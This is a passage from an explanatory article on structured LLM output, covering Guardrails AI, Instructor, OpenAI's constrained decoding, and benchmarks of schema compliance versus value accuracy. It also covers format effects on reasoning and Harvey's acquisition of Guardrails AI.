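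In the same talk, Rajpal compared retrieval, fine-tuning, asking a model to evaluate itself, and guardrails, on criteria including effectiveness, cost and delay. The ratings were her own judgement, without measurements, and she told the audience that she was biased. She rated guardrails, her own approach, weakest on ease of use, because someone had to build a check for every risk. To address that problem, she also launched the company's Guardrails Hub, a public collection of more than 50 ready-made validators.

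### Jason Liu's case for function calling

Rajpal's summit talk left out function calling, but the argument of Jason Liu's talk there, *Pydantic Is All You Need*, depended on it. Liu had written Instructor, a small Python library that lets developers declare the desired output as a Pydantic class. The library sends the class to the provider as a function schema, checks the returned arguments against the class, and returns a Python object instead of a string.

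Liu wanted validators too. A developer can attach a rule to any field in Pydantic, and if a value breaks the rule, Instructor can send the error message to the model and ask it to try again. A rule can also call a model, for instance to check an answer for objectionable content.

This is very close to Rajpal's loop. Liu and Rajpal both wanted a declared specification and a check in code after generation, and both used the error as feedback for the next attempt. They differed over how much else a developer needed. Liu relied on a validation library that many Python programmers already knew and on the provider's function calling, which in 2023 largely tied Instructor to OpenAI's models. Guardrails worked with any model and added its own failure policies and a catalogue of checks.

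Liu's position is useful evidence because he had no stake in Rajpal's company and was enthusiastic about function calling, yet still kept the checks after it. But with his library, a developer who mainly wanted structure could have both the checks and the retries without Guardrails.

### What Rajpal said about the two modes

Rajpal seems to have given no direct opinion on function calling or JSON mode in this period. Her summit talk, her announcement of version 0.3.0, and the published summary of her September 2023 interview with TWIML AI mention neither. Metacast's *Shreya Rajpal on Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) describes her interview for the software publication InfoQ as being about the safety and reliability of applications.

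Rajpal came closest in February 2024, when she described herself as someone who had worked on structured data from OpenAI "at a time when that wasn't a thing". The remark implies that this had since changed. Yet she then used "return only JSON" as her example of an instruction that a model might ignore, and mentioned a collaborator whose prompt warned that somebody would die if the output had the wrong form. That example was three months out of date for OpenAI's newest models, because developers could now request JSON through a setting, JSON mode. It still applied to models without such a setting, and her wider point still held for instructions about tone, topic or truth.

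Her view of the modes therefore has to be inferred from what her company built. Guardrails adopted function calling as a better way to generate an answer but still checked the answer afterwards, and most of its new validators checked content. That fits her argument in May that requirements differ too much between applications for a provider to settle them all. It also fits a simpler commercial explanation, that customers were asking for these features. Rajpal described input validation as one of the most requested features to date and the topic check as one of the most requested validators.

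## Schema-enforced output from 2024, and what was left to check

Rajpal's colleague Joseph Catrambone wrote a comparison of prompting, function calling and JSON mode, which Guardrails AI published on 7 August 2024. OpenAI had launched schema-enforced output, which was stronger than all three, the day before. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

Catrambone (2024), in *Construction Derby*, asked models to extract names and other items from ten easy handwritten texts, ten Wikipedia pages and ten Guardian news articles. Catrambone tested whether the output was valid JSON, whether it matched the schema, and how close the extracted items were to the correct ones. The last test gave partial credit, so "San Francisco, CA" scored 0.891 out of 1 when the correct answer was "San Francisco".

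The OpenAI and Anthropic models nearly always returned valid JSON when the prompt just asked for it, and function calling and JSON mode barely improved on that. On the schema test, function calling usually did worse than the other two methods. Models wrote "human" where the schema allowed only "person", "place" or "thing", or put `null` where a number belonged. They also left out fields, mostly because they ran out of tokens. GPT-3.5 Turbo often copied the word `properties` from the schema and nested its whole answer under it, until the prompt included an example.

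Thirty documents are too few to rank the methods reliably, and Catrambone acknowledged that the dataset was small. An author's note says the article was written before OpenAI publicly released Structured Outputs and remains relevant for open-source models. The list of errors is still useful because Structured Outputs could block most of them.

### How constrained decoding works

Structured Outputs relies on constrained decoding. Suppose a model is about to fill in the field where Catrambone's models wrote "human", and treat each word as one token:

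| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed by the schema | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| human | 0.60 | No | 0 |
| person | 0.30 | Yes | 0.75 |
| place | 0.08 | Yes | 0.20 |
| thing | 0.02 | Yes | 0.05 |

The software sets the probability of "human" to zero, which is called masking. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.40, so it divides each by 0.40 to make them add up to 1 again. In general, an allowed token with probability *p* ends up with *p*/*Z*, where *Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens.

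The allowed tokens change as the output grows. In OpenAI's example, a schema with a single field called `value`, an opening brace is valid at the start but not once the model has written `{"val`. OpenAI therefore converts each schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can describe structures nested to any depth, and consults it after every token. Preparing the grammar slows the first request with a new schema, typically by less than ten seconds but sometimes by up to a minute.

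Masking doesn't look ahead. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a model that should answer 89000 but is about to write "89,000". The grammar blocks the comma, and the model might then add an extra zero and produce 890000, which is a valid number but ten times too large.

Most wrong values don't need such an accident. If a model confused the two rates in Rajpal's credit card agreement, the schema would let it report the cash-advance rate as the purchase rate:

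```json
{"fee_name": "Late payment", "fee_usd": 40, "interest_rate": 29.49}
```

Every token fits the grammar, but the purchase rate is 19.49 percent.

### What OpenAI promised

In OpenAI's tests on complex schemas, its new GPT-4o model with Structured Outputs matched the schema every time, while the June 2023 GPT-4 had scored under 40 percent. Training alone had brought the new model to 93 percent, which OpenAI judged not reliable enough for developers, so it added constrained decoding. This supports Rajpal's 2023 argument that training a model to follow instructions gives no guarantee, although OpenAI enforced the schema during sampling instead of checking the output afterwards.

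OpenAI's current guide promises "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses". There are exceptions:

- The model may refuse an unsafe request. The refusal arrives in a separate field, so a program can detect it.
- The answer may reach its length limit and stop in the middle of an object.
- The schema may use features that OpenAI doesn't support. At launch, for example, developers had to make every field required.
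- If the model called several functions at once, the launch version couldn't guarantee that the calls matched their schemas.
- The model may get stuck and print technically valid output without ever closing the object. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whom Willison quoted in a post on the launch, warned that developers could wait a minute for such a request to hit its limit and would pay for all the useless tokens.

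A program therefore still has to check how the response ended. OpenAI's Ruby example raises an error if the model refused or didn't finish.

This leaves little need to re-ask about format, because nearly every answer has the right form on the first attempt. When an answer does fail, the right fix is often something other than re-asking, such as raising the limit for a truncated answer or rewriting an unsupported schema. The JSON Schema project's case study of .txt, a company that sells constrained generation, makes the broader objection that retries may never succeed. Sanders did see one reason to leave enforcement off: a developer with a very tricky schema might prefer frequent, fast failures to rare, slow ones. Re-asking about content is a separate matter, because 29.49 breaks none of the provider's rules.

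### Which schemas and which providers

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software, and tested how many each of six constrained-decoding systems could handle. The table compares OpenAI with Guidance, an open-source system. "Accepted" is the share of schemas a system processed without an error, and "valid" is the share of accepted schemas for which the output complied.

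| Schemas | OpenAI accepted | OpenAI valid | Guidance accepted | Guidance valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 89% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 30% | 97% | 90% | 96% |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 13% | 92% | 79% | 87% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 9% | 100% | 60% | 69% |

Google's Gemini showed a similar pattern to OpenAI, accepting 86 percent of the function-call schemas but only 8 percent of the smallest GitHub group. Both companies' systems rejected most complicated schemas and nearly always followed the ones they accepted. Rejection is a fairly harmless failure because a developer sees it on the first request, before any customer does. The function-call schemas are also probably the closest to what developers send to a model. The results date from January 2025 and the systems ran on different models, so they don't give a fair ranking. The benchmark also comes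 from the Guidance project's own repository.

Other providers followed. Anthropic's feature was in public beta for two Claude models in November 2025, according to its *Structured outputs*, and Anthropic now guarantees schema compliance through constrained decoding. Amazon's Bedrock service, which hosts models from several companies, offers it too, according to HKU SPACE's *Structured outputs on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). By April 2026, every major API provider offered some form of guarantee, according to the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026).

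### Valid output with wrong values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how often the values inside the JSON are right. They gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, then compared each returned value with a reference answer. The sources were Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and meeting recordings, all converted to text first so that the results wouldn't depend on how well a model processes images or audio.

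The best model got 83.0 percent of values right on the Wikipedia passages, 67.2 percent on the scanned documents and 23.7 percent on the meetings. GPT-5.4 followed the schema on 99.97 percent of the Wikipedia questions, but only 48.6 percent of its answers to them were right in every field. In one meeting, participants set a product's target age at 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35".

These figures overstate the harm. The scoring required exact matches, so "United States" was marked wrong where the reference had "American", as was a correct list in a different order. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. They work for JigsawStack, whose own model was among those tested.

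Reference answers can also be wrong. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports "major errors" in the reference answers of every structured-output dataset studied. Singh and colleagues put the remaining error rate in their Wikipedia set at about 3 percent, far too low to explain the gap between form and content. Strict matching may explain more of the gap.

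Singh and colleagues also switched on schema enforcement for three models, using the 115 meetings:

| Model | Schema followed, before and after | Values correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% |

Enforcement hardly changed how many values were right. Compliance was still well short of perfect, and for GPT-5.4 it dropped. The researchers don't explain this, but they capped answers at 2,048 tokens, so truncation may be part of the reason.

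A semantic check could catch some of these errors. A validator that searched the source text for each returned value would flag "25 to 35" if nobody in the meeting had said it. The same validator would pass 29.49, because that number appears in the credit card agreement. Catching the swapped rate requires a check that connects the number to its label, probably using another model that would make errors of its own.

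### Whether a required format harms reasoning

Enforcing a format might make a model's answers worse, a concern Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) raised in *Let Me Speak Freely?* in the month Structured Outputs launched. They found that models generally did worse on arithmetic and symbol puzzles when they had to answer in a set format, though JSON mode sometimes helped with classification.

Part of the damage came from field order. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always gave the answer before the reasoning, so it never worked the problem out first. With Structured Outputs, GPT-4o mini lost little or nothing. It scored 91.7 percent on arithmetic, compared with 94.6 percent in free prose, and 86.1 percent on the letter puzzle, compared with 83.1 percent.

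Will Kurt of .txt replied that November in *Say What You Mean*. According to Geng and colleagues, he blamed the losses on inadequate prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas. His employer had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but when Geng and colleagues reran three of the tasks with Kurt's prompts, constrained decoding matched or beat ordinary sampling on all of them.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of masking by keeping the prompt the same and switching masking on and off. In six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by 1.6. Most of the newer commercial models they tested lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format.

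Fan (2026) thinks in *Capacity, Not Format* that those commercial models looked immune only because the tasks were too easy for them. On hard mathematics, a long JSON template cut Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 88.7 to 52.5 percent, largely because the model ran out of tokens. GPT-4o mini's score fell by 28 points, and the loss persisted with four times the token budget. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected. Even Claude Opus 4.7 slipped from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on competition problems, though the difference was only seven answers out of 133.

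Fan's main experiments requested JSON in the prompt but didn't enforce it, so they measure the accuracy lost by asking for JSON. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to answer through a function call, accuracy fell from 60 to 10 percent because the model returned the arguments without writing out any reasoning. Letting models reason freely and format the answer afterwards recovered about 80 percent of the loss for Haiku and 87 percent for GPT-4o mini.

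Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) make the best case for masking in *Constrained Decoding*. They prove that if the schema permits the correct answer, masking can't lower that answer's probability, because masking divides it by *Z*, which is never more than 1. In the table above, this raised "person" from 0.30 to 0.75. Their experiments on open models also support this result when the prompt and the expected format are identical.

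The proof assumes the model's earlier reasoning stays the same, and it counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong. That is fair if a program reads the output, though a person would have accepted "89,000". If the schema doesn't allow the correct answer, masking makes that answer impossible. BoundaryML's *Structured outputs create false confidence* gives the example of a user who uploads a photo of an elephant to a program that reads receipts. A model bound to the receipt schema can't reply that the photo isn't a receipt. Developers can mostly avoid this by including an option for such cases in the schema, as OpenAI did in an example that allows `null` for a missing due date.

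On this evidence, masking does little harm by itself, but requiring the final format too early can do a lot. OpenAI had already suggested in its launch announcement putting a separate reasoning field before the answer. The dispute is not a reason to prefer checking the output afterwards, since the early Guardrails prompts also told the model to return only JSON and so had the same drawback.

### Guardrails and Rajpal after Structured Outputs

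Guardrails AI added the new methods to its library. Its undated guide, *Generate structured data*, covers JSON mode and a strict mode that sends the developer's schema to the provider to enforce. For open models distributed through Hugging Face, the library can do the constrained decoding itself with a tool called jsonformer. In each case, the developer can still attach validators to the fields.

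The guide's example shows that such validators need care too. It extracts deliveries from a chat and requires each customer's name to be exactly two capitalised words. The customers include "nelson and murdock" and "polk and wardell", so the rule would reject these names even when the model extracted them correctly.

Rajpal doesn't seem to have commented publicly on Structured Outputs. In an online course on guardrails, she said that what a guardrail can do ranges from the trivial to the complex. She put format checks, including whether JSON fits its schema, at the trivial end, and detecting hallucinations and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) at the complex end. She didn't say that providers had made format checks unnecessary.

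Her company's later projects were about behaviour. In 2025 it launched the AI Guardrails Index, a benchmark for guardrails, and Snowglobe, which tests a chatbot or agent by having simulated users talk to it. Guardrails AI described an airport that had tested its chatbot this way. The show notes for Rajpal's July 2025 interview with Neural Compass list topics including how simulation might be the key to safety at scale and why accuracy is no longer the right metric.

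Rajpal had been more excited by checks on content even before function calling existed, so this does not seem to be a retreat from structured output after OpenAI took over the work. Guardrails AI also kept promoting its validators, with a 2026 guide to running them inside MLflow, a tool for evaluating models.

When Harvey announced its purchase of Guardrails AI on 9 September 2026, Rajpal said that the hard part of shipping AI was "knowing how it behaves on the inputs nobody thought to test". This resembles her 2023 argument about rare inputs, now applied to agents that Harvey says work on legal matters for hours or days. She said this was also why she started the company, a neater explanation than her 2023 account of struggling to control her own small applications.

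Harvey put the library's downloads at more than 250,000 a month, but it may have made the acquisition more for the people. The Next Web's *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* reports that Harvey mainly looks for strong teams in its acquisitions, and that it didn't disclose the price of this one.
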